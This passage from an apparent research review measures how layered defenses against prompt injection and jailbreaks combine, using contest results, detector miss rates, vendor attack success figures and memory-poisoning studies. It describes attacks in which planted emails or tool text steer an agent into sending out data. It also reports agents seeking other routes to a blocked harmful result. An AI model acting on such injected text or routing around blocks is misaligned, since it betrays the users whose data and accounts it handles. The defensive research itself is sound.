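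In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined a probe of a more recent model's activations, those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with a separate classifier by taking a weighted average of their scores. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the combination stopped more attacks than either part alone. It also stopped more than a pair of separate classifiers, whose scores were more closely correlated. A probe can therefore add protection on a capable model, even though the probes around Vicuna added almost none. But the recorded attacks were fixed, and they chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to score it.

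They later had people attack a version of this system built around Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious vulnerability. They could adapt their attacks, so the result is good evidence for the system as a whole. But nobody ran the same test against the probe or the classifier alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Unlike a layer in a stack of independent vetoes, the classifier examines an exchange only if the probe's score is high enough, so an attack that gets past the probe never reaches the classifier.

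## Safeguards around a working assistant: an attack contest and developers' own tests

Participants in a public contest run by Microsoft attacked four defenses both one at a time and all together, unlike the people who attacked Anthropic's probe and classifier. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMail-Inject* that 839 people submitted 461,640 attacks in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025.

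### An inbox open to contestants

The contest simulated an email assistant much like the office manager's. A simulated user made a fixed request, such as a summary of the latest messages, and one of the emails came from the contestant. To win, the contestant had to use that email to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address.

The contest had four levels. The assistant received two emails in the first and ten in the second. In the third and fourth, a search of the mailbox also had to return the contestant's email. The fourth level was the closest to data theft, because for the attack to succeed, the assistant had to find a profit forecast in another email and send it out.

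Contestants knew which defense they faced and roughly how it worked. After each attempt they learned how far the attack had got, but they never saw the assistant's reply. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and the best teams won money.

Each level came in ten versions, with two models and five defense settings:

- spotlighting, combined with an instruction not to obey marked text
- Prompt Shield, Microsoft's text classifier
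- TaskTracker, a probe that compares a model's internal activations before and after it processes the emails, to detect a change of task
- a judge, which is a language model prompted to flag injections
- all of these together

The two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024 and are weak by current standards. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks on later models, 47% succeeded against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 with high reasoning. They also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest. Of these, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

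### Fewer teams beat the full stack

An ordinary attack success rate would be misleading here, because teams often made hundreds of attempts at one version and then reused what worked on the others. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore counted the share of teams that eventually succeeded, out of those that tried. These are the rates for the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defense | Teams that succeeded |
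|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| Judge | 31.8% |
| All four | 16.6% |

The full stack was clearly harder to beat than its best layer, with about half the success rate. The numbers of teams may be small, though (31.8% would fit 7 teams out of 22, for example). Teams also chose which versions to attempt, so those that tried the full stack may have been more skilled than the rest.

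It is harder to say whether the layers compose, because no version of the contest ran without a defense. With four layers, the multiplicative benchmark is the product of their four rates divided by the cube of the undefended rate, p0:

expected rate = (0.600 × 0.529 × 0.440 × 0.318) / p0³ ≈ 0.044 / p0³

If every team could have beaten an undefended assistant, the benchmark would be 4.4%, and the layers would overlap. The stack would meet the benchmark only if p0, the share of teams able to beat an undefended assistant, were about 64% or less. Since 60% of teams succeeded even against the classifier, p0 was probably between 60% and 100%, and the layers overlap for most values in that range.

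The better defenses also took more attempts to beat. Teams that got past the text classifier made 89 attempts on average before their first success, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the judge. The number varied enormously between teams, but the difference between defenses could matter in practice, since a stranger who sends an office 500 suspicious emails may attract attention.

Microsoft strengthened the defenses for the second phase. A leaderboard from that phase, for the level with two emails, lists six teams that beat the judge protecting Phi-3 and three that beat the full stack. With GPT-4o-mini, three teams beat the judge on that level, and none beat the full stack on either level. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed the classifier, TaskTracker and the judge's prompt all at once, and also added a blocklist, extra instructions and input cleaning. They acknowledge that they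 can't say how much each change contributed.

### Replaying the attacks against every detector

The contest also produced data on which attacks each detector misses. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran every detector on 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its sending tool. They ran TaskTracker with three models, but used only the Phi-3 and Phi-4 versions when testing combinations of detectors. The expected rates below assume that the detectors miss attacks independently.

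| Detectors | Miss rate of each | Expected joint miss rate | Observed joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 39.6%, 23.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Text classifier, TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 39.6%, 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| TaskTracker (Phi-3), TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 23.9%, 11.9% | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Text classifier, judge | 39.6%, 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

All four pairs overlap to different degrees. The correlation between misses (phi) is about 0.07 for the first pair, 0.18 for the second and 0.32 for the two versions of TaskTracker. This resembles Yang's result for action checks, where two AI judges shared more misses than a judge and a set of text rules did. Running the same method on a second model helped less than expected from its low miss rate.

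The judge alone caught 99.4% of the 25,323 attacks, missing about 150, and the four detectors in the table together missed about 50. Yet 31.8% of the teams that tried to beat the judge on the fourth level did so. The teams' success rate was much higher than the judge's miss rate because many of the replayed attacks targeted some other defense, and because a persistent team needs only one email to get through.

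The contest data also suggest that detectors and the model's own resistance may complement each other. In the first phase, the assistant called the sending tool in about 19% of the attacks that a detector flagged, but in only 4% of those that no detector flagged. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attack's goal. An email disguised well enough to pass as ordinary business mail may be too vague to control the model.

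That explanation is plausible, but two features of the data exaggerate the difference. The unflagged group includes every attack on the spotlighting versions, because those versions had no detector, and spotlighting itself made tool calls rarer. Contestants also sent some harmless emails to learn how the detectors behaved.

Almost every attack on Phi-3 with spotlighting failed when the assistant had many emails to process. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 couldn't handle the marked text, in which case it would probably have failed at the user's request too. The contest scored only the attacks, so its success rates don't reflect such failures. In a separate check on 1,000 real work emails, the detectors together flagged 10.0%, while no single detector flagged more than 5.7%.

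### An earlier result from image classifiers

Research on image classifiers had already found that combining weak defenses did not produce a strong one. In *Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combined defenses against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. Two were built from parts meant to complement each other, and the third joined three unrelated detectors. An attacker who adapted to the whole combination could still beat each one with only small changes to the image.

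The contest results are consistent with this. The stacked defenses lowered the share of successful teams, but some teams still beat them in the first phase. The attackers in the 2017 study could also calculate how each change to an image would affect the classifier and its defenses, while the contestants had to guess and wait for feedback.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks could beat most of 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Stacks tested only with fixed attacks deserve the same suspicion. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with attacks tailored to three of their own stacks.

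### LlamaFirewall

Meta's LlamaFirewall is an open-source set of safeguards for agents. Its developers published all four rates that the benchmark needs for a pair. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) tested two of the safeguards on AgentDojo. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scans incoming text for attacks. AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to review the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has abandoned the user's goal.

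| Configuration | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |
| Both, expected from the benchmark | 1.2% | 42.4% |

On security, the pair falls between its better layer and the benchmark, so the layers overlap. The shortfall is only about half a percentage point, or roughly three attacks in a test suite with 629 security cases. Utility is almost exactly what the layers' separate losses predict, so they do not seem to interfere with each other.

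This makes LlamaFirewall a more encouraging example than most pairs in the 66 variants. A developer who already runs AlignmentCheck can add the classifier and stop more than a third of the remaining attacks, while losing less than half a point of utility. A developer who starts with the classifier would gain more security by adding AlignmentCheck, but would lose about four points of utility. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could try to word an injection to get past it.

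### Trained models with and without safeguards

Many developers now train their models to resist injections, which adds one layer of defense, and put further safeguards around the models. Some publish attack success rates with and without those safeguards, which is the closest thing to an ablation available for many commercial products.

In late 2025, Anthropic published such figures for Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser. The company compared each model on its own, with the original safeguards, and with an improved set.

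| Model | Model only | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Anthropic says the attacks came from an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The original safeguards stopped about a fifth of the attacks that worked on the Sonnet models, but only 5% of those that worked on Opus 4.5. The improved safeguards stopped at least 80% for every model.

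These figures show that the improved safeguards, as a group, add a lot of protection to a trained model in this test. As with the pipeline for security logs, the figures don't show which safeguard accounts for the gain, or whether two of them catch the same attacks.

To test whether the training and the safeguards compose, Anthropic would also need an untrained model's results with and without the safeguards, the same gap as for Progent with Meta-SecAlign. Comparing two models gives a rough substitute. If Opus 4.5's extra resistance and the improved safeguards each cut the rate by the same proportion as they do separately, then starting from Sonnet 4.5 the expected rate for Opus 4.5 with safeguards is

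8.0% × 1.9% / 13.8% ≈ 1.1%

The observed 1.4% is close to the calculated rate. Each rate is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the difference is fewer than ten attacks. For the original safeguards, the same calculation gives 6.3%, against an observed 7.6%. Trained resistance and outside safeguards therefore come close to composing here, with perhaps a little overlap. This is only an estimate, because the two Claude models differ in more than their resistance to injection, and the adaptive attacker may not have used the same attacks on both.

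Later figures show an even larger effect. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser without safeguards, and 0.5% succeeded with them. Both figures are for the model with extended reasoning on and come from Anthropic's May 2026 system card, the report on tests that a developer publishes with a model. The rate without safeguards is about four times that of the older Opus 4.5, presumably because the attacks had improved, so figures from different system cards are not comparable.

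### One attempt or two hundred

How much safeguards appear to help depends on how often an attacker can try. An earlier article in VentureBeat describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, in which the model controlled a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

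The safeguards therefore prevented only about a quarter of the breaches by a very persistent attacker. Repeated attempts can also shrink the benefit of a much larger reduction in the success rate per attempt. For example, if a safeguard lowers an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 1% per attempt and the attempts are independent, the attacker still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

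Real attempts are not independent. If each had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly include a success, yet all 200 failed in more than a fifth of cases without safeguards. Some scenarios seem to be much harder to attack than others, as some jailbreak goals were.

The benefit of safeguards also depends on the kind of task. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts against Opus 4.6 failed even without safeguards. Safeguards could not improve on that result, so the comparison from the graphical interface is weak evidence about coding.

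Browser tests may be following the same trend. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

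Developers can't measure what other layers add when no attack succeeds, as happened with MELON and the output filter, so they need attacks strong enough to succeed sometimes.

### What OpenAI and Google have published

VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in a single section. It gives a robustness score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. A single score can't show how much of the resistance comes from the model and how much from any safeguards around it, and known attacks are a weaker test than an attacker who adapts.

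Google explains its layers in more detail but gives no attack success rates for them. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists five safeguards that it added to the trained resistance of Gemini 2.5:

- classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files
- reminders around the prompt that keep the model on the user's task
- removal of external images and suspicious links from answers
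- requests for confirmation before risky actions, such as deleting calendar events
- notices that tell users when Google has stopped an attack

The listed layers vary somewhat, which could help them complement each other. Removing a suspicious link can prevent data theft even after an injection has fooled both the classifiers and the model, whereas the notices do not block anything themselves.

Google argues that the layers make attacks harder and more expensive and push attackers towards methods that are easier to spot. That may be true, but the post offers no measurements to support it. The only success rate it gives, more than 99.9%, is for how often Gmail blocks spam, phishing and malware, which is a different problem.

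### A warning label that depends on the model

Unlike a label, which can only influence what the assistant's model does next, a classifier can block an email whether or not the model would have obeyed it. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) measured how much defenses depend on the model by recording everything that passed between an agent's software and its model. The records show whether an attack failed because the model refused or because the software blocked the action after the model had complied.

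The main experiment combined three agent programs, five models and three attacks, with 20 runs of each combination. The attacks arrived as requests from another agent. Of the 900 attacks, the models refused 50% and started but then abandoned another 14%. The software blocked 9% after the models had complied, and the remaining 27% succeeded.

Hermes, one of the three agent programs, had the lowest attack success rate, at 12%. It begins every request from another agent with a warning that the request is untrusted and that the model should not follow instructions embedded in it. OpenClaw only notes where the message came from, and 24% of attacks on it succeeded. Claude Code adds no label, and 45% succeeded.

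The programs differ in other ways, so Han changed only the labels in Hermes, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model. In three separate tests, the attack arrived in a request from another agent, came through a malicious tool already installed, or used a stored memory of an earlier successful attack. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

| Where the label goes | No warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from other agents | 60% of attacks succeeded | Model refused 100% |
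| Tool descriptions | 95% of attacks succeeded | Model refused 100% |
| Stored memories | 35% of attacks succeeded | Model refused 100% |

For tools, the model received a warning that nobody had audited the tool's origin, with a request to review the tool's behavior before using it. The warning did not remove the tool or change the agent's permissions, so the drop from 19 successful attacks to none came entirely from the model's response to the warning.

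The effect will usually be smaller than this, because Han chose the model and attack for which Hermes had differed most from the other two programs. With another model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, 35% of attacks of one type succeeded in Hermes despite its standard warning.

In OpenClaw, the same model went along with that attack in all 20 runs, but the software blocked the harmful action every time. This protection did not depend on the model recognizing the attack. However, after a block the models often tried to reach the same result another way, so the software has to block every route to it.

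All 1,000 of Han's runs, including the label tests, were attacks, so it is unclear how often a model would also refuse a legitimate tool that carried the same warning. The attacks followed fixed procedures, whereas an attacker who knew about the labels might try to forge a more trusted one.

A label of this kind has no miss rate of its own, so it can't be included in the multiplicative benchmark. Researchers can measure only how much it changes a particular model's behavior, so a developer who switches models has to measure it again.

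## What several defenses cost when nobody attacks

Most of the text an agent handles is harmless, so its defenses run mostly when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the drawbacks of four defenses against memory poisoning, using only conversations that contained no attack. In memory poisoning, which is related to prompt injection, an attacker gets an agent to store false or malicious text and rely on it later.

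### Four defenses around an agent's memory

After each turn of a conversation, a model extracts anything worth remembering and saves it. For example, the office manager's assistant might remember that the accountant changed address in March. When asked a question, the agent retrieves the ten most similar memories and uses them to answer.

The conversations came from LoCoMo, a public set of long dialogues with questions about them. Bhowmik used the first 150 turns of five dialogues and 255 questions, which either had answers in those turns or tested whether the agent would decline to answer. Each setup ran three times, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite running both the agent and the defenses that need a model. The accuracy figures cover the 200 ordinary questions, and a question counts as correct if the agent got it right in most runs.

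| Defense | What it does | Blocked or dropped | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | Searches each turn for eight typical injection patterns | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% | +0.7 points |
| Provenance check | Blocks turns that did not come from the user | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% | +0.8 points |
| Anomaly detection | Asks a model whether each turn is suspicious | 9 of 2,250 turns | 1.5% | +4.7 points |
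| Reranker | Asks a model whether to trust each retrieved memory | 169 of 7,650 memories | 3.0% | +0.6 points |
| All four | | 9 turns and 101 memories | 4.5% | +4.7 points |

Together, the two defenses use as many tokens as the sum of what each uses alone, at least to the published decimal place. Anomaly detection makes one call per turn (750 per run) and the reranker makes one per retrieved memory (2,550 per run). Neither number changes when the other defense is running. Bhowmik counts only the defenses' own tokens, so the figures leave out any change in the agent's own token use.

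No defense caused a detectable loss of accuracy. But the 95% intervals extend 2.4 to 4.6 points either way, so a real loss of one or two points could easily have gone undetected.

Bhowmik does not count the 4.7-point gain as a benefit. The anomaly detector blocked one turn in each of three conversations, and a blocked turn changes what the agent extracts from later turns. The defended and undefended agents therefore answered from different memories, and the difference happened to favor the defended one.

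### Why this was a weak test of accumulation

Bhowmik concludes that stacking the defenses increased only token use. But two of the four defenses never blocked anything, and one of them, the provenance check, could not have, because LoCoMo does not record where a turn came from and the check treated every turn as the user's own. A real assistant that stores facts from forwarded mail and web pages would trigger that check far more often.

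The experiment effectively stacked two working defenses, one of which blocked three of 750 turns in each run, so losses had little chance to accumulate. Bhowmik acknowledges that stacked filters might interact on traffic that triggers them more often.

The run-by-run results do contain a sign of interaction. In the three conversations where the anomaly detector blocked a turn, the reranker dropped 104 memories when it ran alone and only 30 in the full stack. In the other two conversations, it dropped 65 alone and 71 in the stack. (These totals are calculated from the published counts.)

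Bhowmik does not call the overall fall an interaction, because the two setups drew on different memory stores. But the blocked turn seems to have made the stores different. In the conversation with the largest fall, every undefended run stored 253 memories, and every run with the anomaly detector stored 268. The detector had changed what reached the reranker, which is an interaction at a handoff even though it reduced false drops here.

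### Memories withheld without a loss of accuracy

The reranker dropped 2.2% of the memories it evaluated, but it dropped at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. Each question draws on ten memories, so a low error rate per memory can affect many questions. If the drops had been independent, they would have affected about 20% of questions.

The reranker judged each memory without access to the question or to the turn that the memory came from. It judged a memory again each time the agent retrieved it, so one mistake could affect several questions. Memories that were dropped at least once were dropped 2.4 times on average.

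To check whether the drops were reasonable, Bhowmik had an outside annotator examine 50 of them without seeing the agent's answers. The annotator judged 46 unjustified and was unsure about the other four. Bhowmik then judged two of those four justified and two unjustified, bringing the total to 48 unjustified drops.

Of the 48 unjustified drops, 22 removed a memory unrelated to the question. The other 26 removed a relevant one, but only three of those were cases where the undefended agent answered correctly and the defended agent failed. An agent can often answer from its remaining memories, so the losses barely lower accuracy. A loss would matter more if the assistant were about to send an invoice and the missing memory were the accountant's new address.

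### Three faults that could pass for results

An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker cut accuracy by 4.4 points. However, the undefended agent had used Gemini, while the reranker and the defended agent had used GPT-4o mini. Bhowmik then ran GPT-4o mini without any defense and found that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. The 95% intervals for both the 2.9 and the remaining 1.5 points include zero. With Gemini throughout, the reranker did not lower measured accuracy.

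No calls failed in the earlier version and its numbers looked plausible, so the change was as easy to miss as the unrequested model version in Yang's study.

The second fault is that accuracy can vary by chance between runs. In one conversation, accuracy was 9.1 percentage points (three of 33 questions) higher with the provenance check than without it, although the check could not block anything. The agent had built a new memory store for each run, and the extraction step does not give the same result every time. The memory software also adds the current date to its instructions to the model, and stores built from the same conversation on different days matched on at most 47 of 150 turns. A single conversation can therefore seem to show that a defense greatly raised or lowered accuracy when it had no effect.

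The third fault appeared only when Bhowmik combined the defenses. The code wrapped each defense around the next, so the reranker could no longer reach the memory store and failed on every question. Bhowmik fixed this before the reported runs.

This fault was easy to notice because it caused a crash. Elsewhere, the earlier code treated a defense call that kept failing as a verdict of "benign" or "trust". If it had handled the wrapping error the same way, the reranker would have let every memory through and appeared not to reduce accuracy.

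### Text that a defense drops from the task

A defense can also make the model leave out part of a document. Suppose the office manager asks for a translation of a supplier's email that includes the sentence "Please confirm the delivery date by Friday." A model trained to ignore instructions in outside text might omit that sentence. The manager might not notice the omission, because the translation would still read well.

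*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, ICML 2026) calls the ability to avoid such omissions "fidelity". Ordinary attack tests cannot measure fidelity because they count a model as having resisted the attack whether it translates a planted instruction or deletes it.

Their benchmark, SecFid, plants text that leads to a different output depending on how the model treats it. In one example, the task is to list every university in a document, and the planted text asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California". A model that treats the question as part of the document adds Stanford to its list, and a model that ignores the question leaves Stanford out. The benchmark has 1,168 cases of this kind across translation, editing, extraction and counting. Two scores follow from them:

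security = 1 − share of cases in which the model obeys the planted text

fidelity = 1 − share of cases in which the model ignores it

None of the 48 configurations scored high on both security and fidelity. Among the commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 63.4% and 90.4%. The next table gives the results for one open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with four defenses that retrain the model or change how it receives outside text.

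| Defense | Security | Fidelity | Planted text handled as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| ISE | 86.0% | 79.7% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 94.3% | 75.3% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |

The fidelity score overstates how well the undefended model handles the text. If the model answers only "California" and never lists the universities, the case still counts in favor of fidelity because the model has not ignored the planted text. The last column is a better measure of whether the text survived. By that measure, SecAlign improved both the model's handling of the text and its security, even though the fidelity score fell by 18 points.

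DefensiveTokens did cause a real loss. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a research note on the same work, examines the 574 cases in which the undefended model obeyed the planted text. With SecAlign, the model treated the text as data in 54% of these cases and ignored it in 37%. With DefensiveTokens, it treated the text as data in only 27% and ignored it in 60%. The two defenses would look almost equally good if judged by attack success rate alone.

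Hermon and colleagues also adapted 252 tool-use scenarios, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 resisted every planted instruction, with fidelity between 53.2% and 72.6%. Undefended Llama 3.3 70B scored lower on both security (72.2%) and fidelity (44.0%), so a more secure model does not always lose more text. SecAlign raised Llama's security to 98.0% but lowered its fidelity to 31.7%.

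Further training can recover some of the loss. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller SecAlign model to prefer handling planted text as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks held out of training, the model ignored the text in 16.8% of cases, down from 53.5%, and still obeyed it in fewer than 1%.

How much omission is acceptable depends on the job. Hermon and colleagues show that, if a system can only keep or drop a suspicious passage, it should drop the passage when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds

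C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

Here C_fid is the harm from dropping a harmless passage and C_sec is the harm from a hijack. If a hijack is 99 times as bad as dropping a harmless passage, the system should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. An agent that moves money should therefore use a lower threshold than a translation service.

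Hermon and colleagues tested each defense separately, so they did not measure how fidelity losses accumulate in a stack. The losses could plausibly grow, because a model cannot translate a sentence that an earlier cleaner has deleted. They also tested only planted text. The planted questions without attack phrases come closest to ordinary mail, and models treated 73.3% of those as data instead of obeying them.

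### When costs add

The layers' extra token use adds up when each layer makes its own calls and leaves the agent's work unchanged, as in the memory study. The total can be large. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a single defense that raised token use on harmless AgentDojo tasks by a factor of 2.51, from 4,654 to 11,698 per task. Bhowmik's percentages are low partly because the agent already uses many tokens to extract memories.

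The token overhead of combined defenses isn't the sum of their separate overheads when a layer changes how much work the agent does. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an agent with Spotlighting and PromptArmor used 2.03 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and one with TaskShield and CommandSans used 3.03 times as many. If the extra tokens simply added, an agent with all four layers would use 4.06 times as many. It used 3.14 times as many, probably because it so often failed before finishing the task.

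Running time can be even more misleading. Tasks took 15.2 seconds on average without defenses, 934.7 seconds with TaskShield and CommandSans, and only 10.8 seconds with all four layers. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that low latency sometimes results from excessive blocking, which fits the four-layer stack. But early failure cannot explain the whole difference between the four-layer stack and the pair, because both used about the same number of tokens. Provider rate limits may also have slowed the pair. Bhowmik avoided reporting times because of such limits.

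### When losses multiply

False blocks follow the rule already given for two layers with independent mistakes. With n layers that each wrongly block a share f of legitimate tasks, the share that survives is

(1 − f)^n

If three layers each wrongly block 5% of tasks, and their errors are independent, 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, of tasks get through. The stack loses 14.3% of tasks, slightly less than the 15% from adding the three rates, because some tasks would have failed at more than one layer. The loss can range from 5%, if all three layers block exactly the same tasks, to 15%, if they never block the same task.

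Real layers can fall between these cases. On 246 legitimate actions, Yang's text rules and a DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms, and six of the actions they flagged were the same. Together they would have blocked 28 actions, compared with about 33 if their mistakes were independent. All six shared false alarms were for harmless commands that looked like data theft or probing. The other four judges each shared at most one false alarm with the rules, so this overlap may be specific to the DeepSeek judge.

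A 5% error rate is much worse if it applies to each tool call instead of each task. If three layers check every call and their mistakes are independent, a task of ten calls would have to pass 30 checks, and only about 21% of tasks would pass them all.

Some defenses intervene far less often. *LivePI* (2026) ran a two-layer defense on 123 ordinary tasks for the agent program OpenClaw. Of 899 tool calls, the defense reviewed eight and blocked one. Even if that block was a mistake, it could have directly ruined only one task.

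### When usefulness collapses

Neither addition nor multiplication allows for a layer that breaks the input of the next one. If h is the share of otherwise successful tasks that fail at a handoff, the survival rate for the three-layer example becomes

0.857 × (1 − h)

If h is zero, 85.7% of tasks survive. If one layer changes the format of every tool call so that the next program cannot read it, h is 1 and no task survives, even though each layer alone still blocks only 5%. Bhowmik's wrapped defenses failed this way on every question. The four-layer stack completed 5% of benign tasks, compared with the about 40% expected from its layers' separate losses, which corresponds to an h of nearly 0.9.

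Refusals can also rise more than multiplying the layers' individual rates predicts, even when no format breaks, as they did with the seven stacked jailbreak safeguards. A total collapse is much easier to detect than a small excess like that. If the three-layer stack preserved 85.7% of tasks, the chance of five randomly chosen tasks all failing would be about six in 100,000.

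## How to design an ablation that tells the three outcomes apart

Many of the stacks described so far are hard to classify because researchers left out a configuration, used too few attacks or let something else change between runs. Planning the ablation in advance avoids most of these problems. Researchers first define the claim and the metrics, choose the configurations, and fix the tasks and the model. They then run fixed attacks followed by adaptive ones, log what passes between the layers, and estimate the interactions before deciding whether the layers compose, overlap or interfere.

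### The claim and the metrics

The claim that layers work well together can be tested only if it specifies the layers, their order, the model, the tasks, the attacks and a tolerance. For example, the tolerance could be that the combined layers let through at most 1.5 times as many attacks as the multiplicative benchmark predicts.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested three defense layers in all eight combinations on a system that answers questions about British building rules from stored documents. It registered ten hypotheses, with their tests and thresholds, before running any attack. The attacker planted documents containing false values, a method related to prompt injection. An attack succeeded only if the answer gave the false value, left out the correct one and was not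 a refusal.

Six of the seven defended configurations met the registered security threshold. However, every configuration that checked the finished answer against its sources met it by refusing 69% to 80% of poisoned queries, and accuracy on clean queries fell by up to 74 points. The paper concludes that an attack success rate (ASR) of zero is not evidence of detection unless the refusal rate is reported with it. An ablation should therefore record refusals as well as ASR, benign utility and attacked utility.

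*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) warns against measuring utility only by comparison, as some researchers do when they ask a judge whether a defended model's answers are better than a reference model's. The defended and undefended models can then get similar scores while both do badly, so a count of completed tasks is safer. It recommends judging detectors by their false positive and false negative rates at the threshold in use, because a detector can rank attacks above clean text very well and still have a badly chosen threshold.

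### Which configurations to run

Suppose the office manager's assistant has a filter, a cleaner and an action check. The filter and the cleaner are redundant because they stop exactly the same attacks. The action check stops half of the attacks that get past them.

| Layers running | Successful attacks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Filter | 20 |
| Cleaner | 20 |
| Action check | 20 |
| Filter, cleaner | 20 |
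| Filter, action check | 10 |
| Cleaner, action check | 10 |
| All three | 10 |

Each common ablation design credits the layers differently, even though the underlying results are the same. The credits below are successful attacks prevented.

| Design | Configurations | Filter | Cleaner | Action check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Add-one-in: filter, cleaner, check | 4 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
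| Add-one-in: cleaner, filter, check | 4 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Add-one-in: check, filter, cleaner | 4 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Half factorial: no defense and the three pairs | 4 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Half factorial: the single layers and the full stack | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Full factorial, average effect | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Shapley average | 8 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 13.3 |

Leave-one-out ablation removes one layer at a time from the full stack. Because the filter and the cleaner stop the same attacks, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both get zero credit. A developer who removed both for this reason would increase the number of successful attacks from 10 to 20.

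An add-one-in ablation starts with no defense and adds one layer at a time. If two layers are redundant, the first one added gets all the credit for the attacks they both stop. The same problem affects Ramakrishnan and Balaji's results, where response verification might have gotten more or less credit if they had added it first.

Shapley averaging, a method from game theory, works out a layer's add-one-in credit for every order in which the layers can be added to the calculation, then takes the mean. The layers themselves run in the same sequence throughout. Three layers can be added in six orders, in which the filter's credits are 20, 20, 10, 0, 0 and 0, so its average is 8.3. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), a paper on the value of training data, treats leave-one-out and Shapley values as different weightings of the same quantity, the change a component makes when it joins a group. Leave-one-out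 counts only the case in which every other component is already present.

Shapley credits add up to the stack's total benefit, here 30 attacks, so they are useful for dividing that benefit among the layers but poor at finding redundancy. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that two identical models can each get positive Shapley credit even though either one makes the other unnecessary. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the opposite problem with leave-one-out, which gives zero credit to each of two parts that do the same essential job.

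A full factorial design tests every subset of the defenses, so the researcher can examine their interactions directly. The filter and cleaner together let through 20 attacks, twice the 10 expected under the benchmark (20 × 20 / 40), so they overlap. The filter and action check together let through 10, which matches the benchmark, so they compose.

Few researchers test all subsets of the layers in a prompt injection defense. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) surveys 19 layered defenses and lists only one tested this way, the chatbot defense in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026). For 16 of the 19, researchers measured contributions by removing or isolating components.

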